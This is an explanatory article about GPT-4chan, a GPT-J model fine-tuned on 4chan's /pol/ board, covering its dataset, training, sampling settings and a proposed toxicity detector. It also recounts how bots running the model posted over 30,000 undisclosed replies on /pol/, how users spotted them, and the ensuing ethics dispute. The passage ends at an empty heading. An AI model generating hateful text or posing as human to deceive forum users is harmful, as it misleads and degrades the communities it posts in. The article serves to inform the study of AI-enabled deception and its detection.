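# GPT-4chan: a language model trained on 4chan's /pol/ board and posted there as bots

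## How GPT-4chan was made: the board, the dataset and the training

GPT-4chan is a language model, a program that continues the text it is given, and it writes like the users of 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher who explains AI papers on YouTube, made it by further training an existing open model on about three and a half years of posts from that board, where racist and antisemitic posts are common. On June 3, 2022, he released a video revealing that bots running GPT-4chan had posted on the board as if they were people, over 30,000 times in several days (The Gradient, 2022). He also put the model online for anyone to download. Many AI researchers objected that he had experimented on people without their knowledge and had given anyone who wanted it a tool for generating hate speech. Kilcher called the project a prank, replied that nobody had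 shown him a concrete harm, and pointed out that the model scored higher than GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model, on a standard test of truthfulness. On June 21, Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning the deployment, and hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed it.

Kilcher made GPT-4chan mostly from things that already existed, namely the /pol/ board, a research dataset of its posts and an open model called GPT-J. Most of what GPT-4chan does follows from how those parts work.

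### 4chan and /pol/

Christopher Poole launched 4chan in October 2003, when he was 15. It is an imageboard, where a user starts a thread by posting a picture and a message to one of the site's boards, and others reply with text, pictures or both. The politics board is known by its address, /pol/. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues, 2016), an early measurement study of /pol/, describes it as a containment board, where 4chan tolerates material that is distasteful even by its own standards to keep it from disturbing the other boards.

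Nobody needs an account to post on 4chan, and nearly everyone posts as "Anonymous". Users are anonymous only to each other, because the site logs internet addresses and hands them over under subpoena. On /pol/, each post also shows the flag of the country it seems to come from, unless the poster picks a joke flag. An ID links each person's posts, but only within a single thread. Every post has a number, and users reply to a post by citing its number, which the site turns into a link. These reply numbers are the most important part of the page for training a model, because they show who is answering whom.

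Most threads on /pol/ end after a few posts, while a small number run into the hundreds. In the summer of 2016, Hine and colleagues found a median of 7 posts per thread and a mean of 38.4. About 57% of posts never got a direct reply.

Threads are also temporary, because a board has room for only a limited number of live ones. Each new thread pushes out the thread that has gone longest without a new post. Posting in a thread "bumps" it back to the top, but on /pol/ this stops working after 300 bumps. 4chan archives threads that drop off the board for seven days, then deletes them permanently. Moderation is light. Volunteers, whom users call janitors, can delete posts and threads and recommend bans, and paid staff decide on the bans.

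### The /pol/ dataset

Because of the seven-day rule, anyone who wants the board's history has to collect it at the time. Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) did so for *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, and released 3,397,911 threads containing 134,529,233 posts, dated from June 29, 2016 to November 1, 2019. Every five minutes, their program fetched the list of live threads and compared it with earlier lists. When a thread was no longer on the list, the program took the finished copy from 4chan's archive.

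The dataset is nearly complete, but it lacks 22 days of posts because of failures in the collection system. The program also could not fetch about 6% of threads, apparently because janitors had removed them, so the dataset leaves out some material that moderators would not allow even on /pol/. For the roughly 27% of posts that included an image, it records the file's name and dimensions but not the image itself, so text that was funny or vicious only as a caption loses its context.

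Users with US flags wrote about half of the posts, 68 million. Traffic followed the news, averaging 112,300 posts a day over the whole period and reaching 390,000 on the day of the 2016 US presidential election. Donald Trump was the most mentioned name, appearing in 1.83% of posts. Kilcher, writing as ykilcher, warned in the model card *GPT-4chan* (the page that documents the model's data, uses and limits) that the model's output would overrepresent the political topics of those years. The training data ends before the COVID-19 pandemic, which /pol/ users must have discussed a great deal.

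Papasavva and colleagues measured how hateful the posts were with Google's Perspective API, which uses models trained on crowd workers' ratings to score comments from 0 to 1 on several scales. They scored every post except the 2.3% that had no text. The TOXICITY scale measures how rude or disrespectful a comment is, and SEVERE_TOXICITY measures the same thing but is less sensitive to friendly swearing. Of the scored posts, 37% were above 0.5 for TOXICITY, 27% for SEVERE_TOXICITY and 35% for insults.

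Most scored posts (63%) have a TOXICITY score of 0.5 or less. In the paper's topic analysis, one of the leading word clusters for 2018 includes "thank", "Christmas" and "hope" alongside obscenities. The other 37% still amounts to about 49 million posts, and a reader of the board would struggle to avoid them. If toxic posts were distributed at random, 96% of seven-post threads would contain at least one. The real figure is lower because toxic posts surely cluster, but a model trained on whole threads will still encounter abuse and small talk in the same conversations.

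The 0.5 threshold is a convention that other researchers have also used. *Palette of Language Models* (2025), for instance, uses it to pick 2,000 toxic posts from the dataset for an experiment in which language models had to write civil replies. More importantly, the scores can be wrong. Friendly obscenity may score high, while coded contempt, which is common on /pol/, may score low. Users put triple parentheses around a name to mark the person as Jewish, so punctuation alone can turn a sentence about who owns a newspaper into an antisemitic accusation. They also use old, nearly neutral words as terms in conspiracy theories. A classifier trained on ordinary comment sections may well miss these meanings, and it doesn't take into account the image posted with the text. Papasavva and colleagues describe the slang but did not measure how much of it the classifier missed, so 37% should be read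 as the share of openly rude posts. The share with hateful meaning could be higher or lower.

Slang of this kind is one reason researchers want /pol/ text. In *4chan & 8chan embeddings*, Voué, De Smedt and De Pauw (2020) used more than 30 million messages from the /pol/ boards of 4chan and its offshoot 8chan to compute word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists, so a code word used like a slur ends up near slurs, and a hate-speech detector can use that. Papasavva and colleagues likewise recommended their dataset for training language software and for modelling slang, so training a model on it was an expected use.

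### What GPT-J had learned, and what one more pass changed

GPT-J is the work of Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki, and EleutherAI, a collective that publishes open AI models, released it in 2021. It is a base model, which means that its makers trained it only to continue text and did nothing afterwards to make it helpful or safe. It reads and writes in tokens, short pieces of text that are often whole words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training then compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, through a quantity called the loss:

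L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here x₁, x₂, … are the T tokens of a training text, the sum runs over all of them, and p is the probability the model assigns to the true next token given the tokens before it. If the text is "rye keeps for a week" and the model assigns "week" a probability of 0.25 after the first four words, that token adds 1.39 to the sum. A probability of 0.5 would add only 0.69. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, 6.05 billion numbers in GPT-J's case, to lower L. L measures how well the model predicts what people write, not whether the text is true or decent.

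GPT-J was trained on 402 billion tokens from the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection that EleutherAI compiled from books, academic papers, computer code, web pages and other sources. EleutherAI warns on GPT-J's model card that the Pile contains profanity and other abrasive language, and that offensive output can appear without warning. GPT-J could therefore produce offensive text even before Kilcher fine-tuned it. It was also capable for its time and size, scoring close to the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on tests of word prediction and everyday reasoning.

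Fine-tuning uses the same loss on a narrower body of text. Kilcher started from GPT-J's trained weights and, following the guide that came with its code, trained the model for one epoch on the /pol/ dataset instead of the Pile. An epoch is one complete pass through the training data, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, and developers often run several.

If the average post came to 40 tokens (an assumption, for scale only), one pass through the posts would cover about 5.4 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the tokens GPT-J had already been trained on. Wang's notes on the training code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *mesh-transformer-jax* page, give a fine-tuning speed of about 5,000 tokens a second on a small unit of Google's machine-learning hardware. At that rate the pass would take about twelve days. The whole project took roughly three months, according to messages on Kilcher's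 Discord server that The Gradient summarized.

The /pol/ posts were a hundredth of the text the model was trained on, but they can still dominate its output because they came last and the loss didn't penalize the model for changing. Each training step made the next word of some /pol/ post slightly more probable and the words GPT-J would have preferred less probable. The grammar and general knowledge learned from the Pile mostly remained useful for predicting /pol/ posts, so the training did little to erase them. It changed the model's predictions about who is speaking and what they are likely to say.

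Early users saw the effects of both the /pol/ training and the underlying model, GPT-J. Kilcher announced the model on Reddit, as ykilcher, in *This is the worst AI ever*, and readers tried it and shared the results. One typed "hi" and got a rant about immigrants and Black Americans, with slurs. That is a plausible opening post on a politics board, and the prompt gave the model no other context. Another typed "The meaning of life" and got a paragraph of earnest self-help about overcoming obstacles, which a fellow user attributed to GPT-J. A third typed "My name is John", and the model completed a well-known copypasta, a block of text that forum users paste repeatedly. This is consistent with training for one epoch. The model trained on each post only once, which makes word-for-word recall of any single post unlikely, but a copypasta appears in many posts. These reports are anecdotes from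 people who were amusing themselves and chose what to share.

Kilcher judged the result "good, in a terrible sense", in a remark from the video that *Automated Trolling*, a university case study, quotes.

### How a thread becomes training text

A language model takes in text as one long string of tokens, so Kilcher had to flatten the board's branching threads. The best public evidence of how he did this is an output that a user pasted into Kilcher's Reddit thread. In it, each post starts with a row of dashes, followed by the post's number, the number of the post it replies to, if any, and the text.

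An invented thread about bread shows how a thread is flattened into a single string. In post 5001, someone asks which loaf keeps longest. In post 5004, someone replies to 5001 that rye keeps for a week, and in post 5009, someone replies to 5004, "only if you hide it from the children." The numbers skip because other people are posting elsewhere on the board in the meantime. In the flattened string, the posts appear in order, each as dashes, its number, the number of the post it answers, if any, and its text. The second post, for example, becomes dashes, 5004, 5001 and the claim about rye.

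The training program now has the model predict what comes next at every point in that string, and the model learns different things at different points. After a row of dashes, the best guess is a number somewhat larger than the last post's. After that number, the most likely continuation is often a number that already appears earlier in the string, so the model gets better at choosing whom to answer. Once 5004 appears as the post to answer, words about rye and shelf life become more probable than words about football. The model learns the notion of a "reply" without anyone programming it, because learning it lowers the loss. GPT-J can take in 2,048 tokens at a time, which is about fifty posts at the assumed 40 tokens a post, enough for most threads in full.

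The pasted output contains no flags, names or poster IDs. The training text probably left them out too, in which case GPT-4chan could follow an argument from post to post but could not tell whether two posts had the same author. The format also suits a bot, because a program can copy a live thread into the same layout, add a row of dashes and the number of the post to answer, and have the model generate the rest.

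### How the model picks its words

To complete a text, a program repeatedly picks the next token using the model's probabilities. Always picking the most likely token tends to produce dull, repetitive text, so most programs pick at random, with two settings that make unlikely tokens rarer. Kilcher's model card recommends a temperature of 0.8 with a top-p of 0.8, or a related filter called typical-p at 0.3.

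Temperature makes the differences between the probabilities larger or smaller. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that after "rye keeps for a" the model gives "week" 0.50, "month" 0.30, "day" 0.15 and "lifetime" 0.05 (invented figures again). At a temperature of 0.8 these become roughly 0.55, 0.29, 0.12 and 0.03. Top-p then removes the least likely words. Starting with the most likely word, the program keeps only as many as it needs to reach a total of p. With p at 0.8, it keeps "week" and "month" and can't choose the other two. The sample code further down the same card, which Kilcher copied from GPT-J's documentation, sets p to 0.9, which would keep "day" as well.

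Both settings push the output toward common phrasing, so GPT-4chan leaves out many of the board's rarer turns of phrase. Its posts should therefore be somewhat more typical of /pol/ than real posts are on average, with fewer odd and marginal ones.

### Using two models to detect toxicity

The uses Kilcher lists in the model card include studying discourse in anonymous communities and detecting toxic text. Boing Boing's *ai text generator trained on 4chan* (2022), posted the day after the video, describes toxicity detection as the purpose of the project. The method compares how likely a text is under GPT-4chan with how likely it is under GPT-J. Kilcher reports "promising zero-shot results" from initial experiments, meaning results obtained without labelled examples of toxic text, but the card gives no figures.

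One natural way to write the comparison, for a text x of T tokens, is

s(x) = (1/T) · [log p₄chan(x) − log p_J(x)]

where p₄chan(x) and p_J(x) are the probabilities that GPT-4chan and GPT-J give to the whole text, each of them the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A positive score means that fine-tuning on /pol/ made the text more likely. The numbers below are invented, for three texts of ten tokens each.

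| Text | Log-likelihood, GPT-J | Log-likelihood, GPT-4chan | Score per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A library's notice of its opening hours | −30 | −34 | −0.4 |
| An insult to an ethnic group, in board slang | −52 | −37 | +1.5 |
| A friendly plea to keep a thread alive, in board slang | −48 | −36 | +1.2 |

The first two rows show why the method needs a second model. Under GPT-4chan alone, the library notice (−34) is more likely than the insult (−37), but only because plain English is easy to predict. Subtracting GPT-J's figure removes that advantage. The insult is e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times more likely under GPT-4chan than under GPT-J, while the notice is less likely.

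The problem is in the third row, because the score measures how much more a text resembles /pol/ than the Pile, not how toxic it is. By the dataset's own scores, 63% of /pol/ posts with text fall at or below the usual threshold for toxicity. A perfect detector of /pol/ style would flag every post on the board and, by that standard, be wrong more often than right. It could also miss cruelty in polite prose, slang that arose after 2019, or abuse of a kind so common in the Pile that GPT-J already predicts it well. The comparison's one advantage is that it could catch coded language that a general classifier misses, since GPT-4chan was trained on many uses of the triple parentheses and GPT-J presumably on far fewer. A test on labelled data would be needed to show whether this gain outweighs the false alarms.

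*Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) tested a related idea. It detects toxic requests using the raw scores a chat model gives to possible first words of its reply, such as "cannot", because a model with safety training is more likely to refuse such requests. On ToxicChat, a set of labelled prompts, the detector caught 42.54% of the toxic prompts while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. This result does not directly support Kilcher's version, because the method relies on safety training, which neither GPT-J nor GPT-4chan had.

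## What the bots did on /pol/ and how users noticed

Kilcher ran his bots on /pol/ in May 2022, a little over two weeks before he revealed them. The idea grew out of Elon Musk's claim that Twitter had far more bots than the company's estimate of 5%, according to Input's *This AI posted on 4chan for days before being unmasked*. Kilcher first planned to write a paper treating the run as a kind of Turing test, as The Gradient learned from messages on his Discord server. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kilcher dropped the paper but went ahead with the bots.

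### The run

Kilcher bypassed the board's barriers to automated posting and started with a single bot. The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile* (2022) reports that its posts showed the flag of the Seychelles and that users named it "seychelles anon" ("anon" is the board's word for any anonymous poster). In its first 24 hours it posted about 1,500 times, or once every 58 seconds, day and night. Kilcher turned it off after 48 hours because, he said, many users could tell by then that it was a bot.

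For the last 24 of those 48 hours, nine other bots were also posting, according to The Next Web, which gives the fullest chronology. Together the bots wrote about 15,000 replies that day, which Kilcher said was more than 10% of all posts on the board. He then revised the bots and ran them for one more day, bringing the total to over 30,000 posts in about 7,000 threads.

| Stage | Bots | Posts |
|---|---|---|
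| First 24 hours | 1 | about 1,500 |
| Next 24 hours | 10 | about 15,000 |
| One more day, after changes | several | about 13,500 or more (by subtraction) |
| Whole run | | over 30,000 |

News reports differ on the numbers of bots and posts. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) attributes the 15,000 posts to the nine extra bots alone. Ten seems more likely, because ten bots at the first one's pace would write exactly 15,000 posts a day. Mellor's *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (2022) gives 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, which matches that rate if those were the two days when several bots were running.

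The figures for how many bots there were, how long they ran, how much they posted and in how many threads come only from Kilcher's video, as does the 10%, and the reporters repeated them. Other people could check some of his numbers, because outside archives keep /pol/ posts after 4chan deletes them. A commenter in ykilcher's Reddit thread linked to an archive search that showed the Seychelles posts from May 16 to 19, which is also the best evidence for when the bots ran. Kilcher also logged the bots' exchanges with users and offered the logs to researchers who contacted him.

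### How much of the board the bots wrote

Kilcher's claim that the bots made "more than 10 percent" of the posts on /pol/ that day is plausible. Their 15,000 posts equal 13.4% of the /pol/ dataset's average of 112,300 posts a day. The Next Web puts the board's traffic in 2022 at around 150,000 posts a day, which makes the share 10%, or 9.1% if that figure excludes the bots' posts. The share exceeds 10% only if the board had fewer than 150,000 posts that day, including the bots' posts, which would be ordinary for /pol/.

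The bots made 30,000 posts across 7,000 threads, or about 4.3 per thread. Papasavva and colleagues found that threads averaged 39.6 posts, so the bots would have written about one post in nine in a thread of that length. The real proportion must have varied a lot with thread length.

The bots posted in 7,000 threads. Users in the dataset started about 2,800 threads a day, or 8,400 in three days, and the three-day figure for 2022 would be about 11,200 if threads grew in line with posts. The bots' total is therefore equal to roughly 60% to 85% of the threads users would start in that time, although some of the 7,000 were probably already live when the run began. Anyone who read more than a few threads during those days very likely saw a bot's post. Kilcher told The Verge that users wondered "why some person from the seychelles would post in all the threads", which by his own numbers was only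 a slight exaggeration.

### What gave the bot away

The Seychelles flag probably mattered most at the start. Poster IDs don't carry over between threads, so readers normally can't tell that the same person is active in a hundred of them. A bot with a US flag would have blended in with the many other posts that carry one. A reader who kept seeing the rare Seychelles flag would assume that the posts came from one person, and could then notice that this person never stopped posting to sleep.

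Users started threads to work out who the poster was. Some suspected a government agent, which is a standing worry on the board, and others suspected a group. Mellor quotes a user who wrote that "this is many, a team, and they are here for a reason". Some said it was a bot, but others disagreed because the replies did not read like a bot's. Input reports that one user pointed out the poster had mentioned a "wife".

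Mentioning a wife is not evidence that a poster is human if the poster might be a language model, because people on /pol/ mention their wives and the model learned to imitate their posts. But according to The Gradient, even the users who decided that the poster was a bot never suggested that it was a language model. If users took "bot" to mean a program that repeats stock messages, they had good reason to think that a poster who gave relevant replies and talked about family was not a bot.

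Reports differ on which clue convinced users that the poster was a bot. The Gradient and Input emphasize how often it posted, while Mellor and The Next Web emphasize its many empty replies. Both clues probably played a part. The high posting rate was suspicious, but it could also have come from a team working in shifts, as some users believed. It is much harder to explain why people would post so many empty replies.

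The bots' empty replies came from the training data. Real users sometimes reply without text, but they usually attach an image when they do. The dataset lacks the images, so a post that was only a picture would appear in the training text as a post number with nothing after it. GPT-4chan therefore learned to generate some blank posts, and the bots, which could not post images, posted them with no content. If they did so as often as posts in the dataset lack text (2.3%), the first bot would have left about 35 empty replies a day, and all ten bots together about 345. The sampling settings on the model card could have pushed the number higher. A post can begin with almost any word, so no single opening word is very likely, and ending the post immediately may have been one of the likelier options.

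Many users took roughly two days to realize that something was wrong, according to Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic*. *Automated Trolling* similarly reports that users needed a few days to tell the bots from the federal agents they suspected. Kilcher also said that 4chan blocked him at some point.

### Accusations after the shutdown

Engadget reports that users kept accusing each other of being bots for days after Kilcher turned his off. One wrote, "I'm not even sure I'm not a bot anymore." Kilcher said in the video that people were still discussing what it means to have AIs on the site, and that "Seychelles" had become slang there.

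Suspicion of this kind can make people worse judges. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, followed a Reddit community for a year as its members judged whether images and videos were real or AI-generated. On posts where the submitter had supplied the right answer, the community was correct 72% of the time. It tended to err by calling real media fake, and this tendency grew over the year as members became more suspicious. The same may have happened on /pol/, but there is no count of accusations from before and after the run. The board was already distrustful before the run. "Shill", an insult for someone who posts on another's behalf, is among the leading topic words in the dataset for three of its four years.

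### Did the bots pass as human?

Mellor wrote that the bots often passed for human. Some users clearly took GPT-4chan for a person, at least for a day or two. That is weak evidence of how well the model imitated people, mainly because Kilcher had no control group.

Accusations that the posters were bots are hard to interpret without a control group, since /pol/ users also accuse real people of being fake. A control group could have been ten people posting alongside the ten bots, under similar flags and at a similar rate. If users had accused these people of being bots as often as they accused the actual bots, the bots would have passed. The users also hadn't agreed to a test and didn't know they were in one, so most had no reason to look for a machine, whereas a judge in a Turing test knows that one of the two participants is a machine and can ask questions to find out which.

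A much simpler program might also have done well. Another commenter in ykilcher's Reddit thread remembered a bot on EFnet, an old chat network, that used no machine learning. It picked an uncommon word from someone's message, searched a log of old chats for lines containing that word, and posted one of them as its reply. The commenter said it convinced dozens of people that it was a person, though this is only one person's recollection. A bot that reused old /pol/ posts in the same way would have been a natural baseline, and Kilcher's numbers don't show that GPT-4chan would have done better.

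Bots can also pass as human easily on /pol/. Posts are short and anonymous, and so many are strange that readers will probably assume a person wrote even a non sequitur. In his video, Kilcher praised the model for responding to context and talking coherently about events that happened long after its training data ended, but he told The Verge that the bots made "somewhat incoherent statements about themselves". Both descriptions can be true. A live thread already contains the news under discussion, so the model can draw on it when writing a reply. But if the bots wrote each reply from the text of one thread, as seems likely, they had no access to what they had said in others, and the same bot could claim to be married in one thread and single in another.

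Most users reportedly never noticed that the Seychelles poster was not alone. This looks like Kilcher's best evidence, but the nine extra bots could have gone unnoticed without writing especially human text. Most posts on /pol/ get no direct reply, whoever writes them. At the 2016 rate of 57%, about 17,000 of the bots' 30,000 posts would have gone unanswered. The flags may also have helped the bots go unnoticed. If the nine had common flags, readers could not connect one bot's posts across threads. If they also had the Seychelles flag, as The Verge's description suggests, readers may have seen all ten bots and taken them for one poster.

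A controlled study gives a better idea of how much fine-tuning helps a model pass as human. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) recruited 250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to label tweets as human or AI-written. The human tweets dated from before March 2022 and covered eleven contentious subjects, such as abortion and Brexit. The AI tweets came from OpenAI's standard GPT-4o in one part of the study and from a copy fine-tuned on 2,000 real tweets in the other. Each part had its own human tweets for comparison, which the /pol/ run lacked.

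| Source of the AI tweets | Judgments | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as supplied | 3,640 | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on tweets | 3,360 | 53.9% |

Guessing would give 50%, so fine-tuning removed about two-thirds of people's small advantage. If fine-tuning made no difference, a gap this large would turn up less than once in a thousand tries (p = 0.0007). The change in style helps explain the result, since GPT-4o originally wrote longer tweets than people do and used far more emojis, and fine-tuning almost eliminated both differences. The accuracy of software detectors trained on each model's own output also fell, from 99.9% to 71.6%.

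These percentages don't carry over to GPT-4chan. GPT-4o is a much stronger model than GPT-J, and the participants were not regulars who knew the community's habits. But GPT-4chan was trained on far more text from its board, and because GPT-J was a base model, fine-tuning didn't have to remove a polite assistant's style. A reader who saw only a single GPT-4chan post would plausibly have done little better than guess.

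Dawkins and colleagues tested only what people and software can tell from the text. They advise anyone looking for real influence campaigns to check how often an account posts and whether accounts act together. /pol/ users caught the Seychelles bot in a similar way. Its flag let them connect its posts and see how fast it was posting, which participants in the study could not have seen.

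## The positions: a harmless prank, a useful model misused, an act deserving censure

Kilcher trained a model on /pol/ posts, used it to run bots that posted on the board as if they were people, and published the model's weights for anyone to download. People could approve of or condemn each of these acts separately, but the debate often failed to distinguish them. Few critics objected to the training on its own, and most of the disagreement was about the posting and the publishing.

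The word "release" caused some of the confusion, since it can mean either publishing a model or deploying bots. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, uses the word in the title of *Incident 259*, in which Kilcher "built, made publicly available, and released" the model. "Released" apparently refers to the posting, because the description below the title lists building, publishing and deploying the bots.

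### Kilcher's defence

Kilcher gave Vice his fullest defence. He answered the complaint that he had experimented on people without their consent by saying that he was not an academic: "I'm a YouTuber and this is a prank and light-hearted trolling." He had limited how long and how much the bots posted, and had withheld their code, which he described to The Verge as the hard part of the engineering. He also argued that /pol/ users expect bots and foul language, and invited sceptics to spend time there and ask whether one more source of the same style changes anything. He said his critics had never named a concrete harm.

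The limits Kilcher mentioned matter because his own model card, as quoted by The Gradient, advises against real-world use unless the model's behaviour is well understood and the user enforces strict limits on "scope, impact, and duration". The bots wrote about a tenth of the board's posts on their busiest day, which makes it harder to call the scope strictly limited, although Kilcher could say that he kept to one board for a few days.

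Kilcher also claimed that the project was useful. He told Vice that he published the model so that others could reproduce his results, and that some of those results had exposed weaknesses in current benchmarks. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was all a prank, unless the prank was only the posting. The benchmark results came from training and testing the model, and Kilcher could have got all of them without posting anything on 4chan.

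The posting could show that one person can fill a busy forum with machine-written text while its users argue over who is behind it. The Next Web credited both Kilcher and his critics with raising awareness of such threats. In a footnote, Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes GPT-4chan as "widely condemned within the research community", but also uses it to show how easily an independent developer can build a harmful model from public data. Training the model was enough to show this, without posting its output to the board.

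Many of Kilcher's defenders were also talking about the training. In tweets that The Gradient collected, Milad Khademi Nori wrote that it must be acceptable to train such models for illustrative and academic purposes. Kristin Tynski was glad the conversation was happening and told Kilcher that he would not be the first to make a malignant fine-tuned model. She was probably right, since a commenter in ykilcher's Reddit thread said they had fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an earlier EleutherAI model, on old posts from another 4chan board about a year before, "just to relive that era". Other defenders, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, argued that the model could help combat hate speech. These are fair arguments for making the model, but they don't defend using it to post on 4chan.

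Kilcher offered one criticism of himself. He told The Verge that he would mostly fault "the decision to start the project at all", since he could have spent the time on something equally impactful that did the community more good. His best-known critics objected to what he did with the model once he had it, not to his starting the project.

### Accepting the model but not the bots

Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student in complex systems and data science at the University of Vermont, opened the discussion *Decision to Post* on the model's Hugging Face page, writing as KCramer. She said she could understand training a model on 4chan data and comparing its truthfulness with other models', but not letting it make 30,000 unfiltered posts. "Someone is responsible for that content, and I think that someone is you," she told Kilcher. When he replied that Hugging Face was the wrong place for this discussion,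 she answered that, whatever the right place was, "the bots you make speak for you".

Cramer told Vice that she found GPT-3's guardrails "deeply annoying", thought they distorted results, and could understand the impulse to play pranks on them. But she said Kilcher had "essentially invented a hate speech machine", used it 30,000 times and released it. Her objection therefore covers releasing the model as well as posting with it.

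Her estimate of the damage is less reliable. She prompted the demo with harmless tweets four times, got objectionable output three times, and guessed that perhaps 20,000 of the bots' posts were toxic, but four prompts are far too few to support that. If the bots' posts were toxic at the same rate as the /pol/ dataset, in which 37% of scored posts exceed the usual toxicity threshold, the number would be about 11,000. The argument that Kilcher is responsible for what his bots wrote doesn't depend on which figure is right.

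Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, agreed with Cramer in the same thread but was mainly concerned that anyone could download the model. "There is nothing wrong with making a 4chan-based model and testing how it ..." Oakden-Rayner wrote. Medical researchers often share sensitive data only with registered applicants who describe their project and sign an agreement, and Oakden-Rayner wanted the same for models like this one. The bots' posting on 4chan, which no ethics board would have approved, was evidence of what people might do with open access.

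This complaint was narrower than Oakden-Rayner's first one. On June 3, the day of the video, Oakden-Rayner tweeted that the model was "explicitly designed to produce harmful content". Kilcher, who designed the model, objected to that description two days later. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), a paper on how model hubs govern what their users upload, nonetheless calls GPT-4chan a "large-language model for hate speech". That phrase is fair if it describes what the model often writes, but if it describes what the model is for, it assumes an answer to the question of purpose. Oakden-Rayner's later position avoids that problem by objecting only to uses of the model and access to it.

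Andrey Kurenkov, the Stanford PhD student who wrote The Gradient's account, reached a similar view. He thought GPT-4chan could save researchers some time in studying hate-speech detection, but that Kilcher should have given it only to people who asked for it and explained why they wanted it. He objected to the posting because the bots reinforced the board's culture, if only slightly. He thought Kilcher's actions were harmful and unethical to some extent, though not "grossly" so, and that doing even slightly bad things for entertainment or controversy is wrong.

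Some critics interviewed by Vice rejected the whole project. Os Keyes, a PhD candidate at the University of Washington, called it "a vapid project from which nothing good could come". Arthur Holland Michel, who writes on AI for the International Committee of the Red Cross, said that building the system, posting with it and then releasing it seemed "not right". Neither argued separately against training the model. Michel's concern was scale, which becomes a problem only when someone posts the output.

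### The condemnation letter

Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Rob Reich, a political scientist there, circulated their statement on June 21, two weeks after the argument on Hugging Face. Its title, "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan", names the act it is about. The text is only a few paragraphs long, and its argument can be set out in six steps and a conclusion:

1. Language models, and foundation models more generally (large models that people adapt to many tasks), are powerful and could cause significant harm.
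2. The AI community does not yet have norms for developing and deploying them responsibly.
3. Its members must still condemn practices that are clearly irresponsible.
4. Training a model on toxic speech can be reasonable, for instance to detect or understand toxicity.
5. Kilcher did something else. He used the model to post over 30,000 imitations of hateful comments, without identifying them as a bot's, on a board linked to white-supremacist violence.
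6. This deployment "does not meet any test of reasonableness".

The signatories conclude that Kilcher's actions deserve censure and that he undermines the responsible practice of AI science.

The second and third steps seem to conflict, since it is fair to ask how a practice can be clearly irresponsible when no norms exist. The best answer is that some cases can be judged without a detailed code. People knew that deceiving strangers for fun was questionable long before language models existed, and a community can condemn an obvious case while still arguing over difficult ones.

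Written guidance was scarce. On May 17, while the Seychelles bot was posting, Liang and colleagues published a call for norms on releasing foundation models. The AI companies Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published best practices in June, but these were voluntary and addressed to companies. Brookings, a Washington think tank, wrote in a newsletter later that month that Kilcher "obviously ignored" them when he released the model on 4chan. He could not have, because the bots had finished posting in May.

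The letter relies mostly on the sixth step of its argument but gives it little support, because it never defines a test of reasonableness. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* interprets the test as one of purpose, which Kilcher fails because he was not trying to advance the detection or understanding of toxic speech. Liang's tweet about the letter, which *Automated Trolling* reproduces, supports this reading. He wrote that there are scientifically valuable reasons to train on toxic text, "but the deployment of GPT-4chan lacks them."

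A bad reason is not enough for censure, though, since people do many pointless things that wrong nobody. The argument also depends on the deception and the hateful content from step five. The deception makes the argument hard for Kilcher to answer. His demand for a concrete harm does not address it, since someone who thinks it wrong to pass off a machine as a person will think so even if nobody was hurt. His better reply is that users of an anonymous board do not expect to know who they are talking to, and the letter does not address this.

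The reference to violence is weaker support. The letter mentions the mass shooting in Buffalo, New York, in which a white supremacist killed ten Black people on May 14, 2022. The shooting shows that some readers of the board may be dangerous, but not that Kilcher's bots made any of them more so. The letter also doesn't mention that the archived Seychelles posts begin on May 16, two days after the shooting, the detail that would have helped its case most.

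The letter barely addresses the publication of the model's weights and never mentions Hugging Face or downloads. It uses the word "release" once, in a sentence about Kilcher's claim that it was all a prank, where it could mean either publishing the weights or posting the bots. Later accounts overstated what the letter condemns. *Automated Trolling* describes it as censuring the release of the model, and AI Business reports that the signatories condemned the model's "creation", which is the one act the letter concedes can be reasonable.

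More than 200 people had signed the letter when Analytics India Magazine covered it, and 360 had by July 5. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Joelle Pineau of Meta, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, Miles Brundage of OpenAI and Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere. Kurenkov signed too. Cramer and Oakden-Rayner are not on the list.

Two other signatories, Antonis Papasavva and Savvas Zannettou, had helped create the /pol/ dataset. Papasavva and colleagues had recommended the data for training language software, so the two would have contradicted themselves by signing a letter against all such training. They could sign this one because of the fourth step.

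| | Training the model | Posting with it | Publishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilcher | Accepts | Accepts, as a prank | Accepts |
| Cramer | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Oakden-Rayner | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts only for registered researchers |
| Kurenkov | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts only with controlled access |
| Condemnation letter | Can be reasonable | Rejects | Takes no clear position |

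Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, at first took a position between Kilcher's and Oakden-Rayner's, disapproving of the posting on 4chan but leaving the model available to download.

### What Kilcher intended

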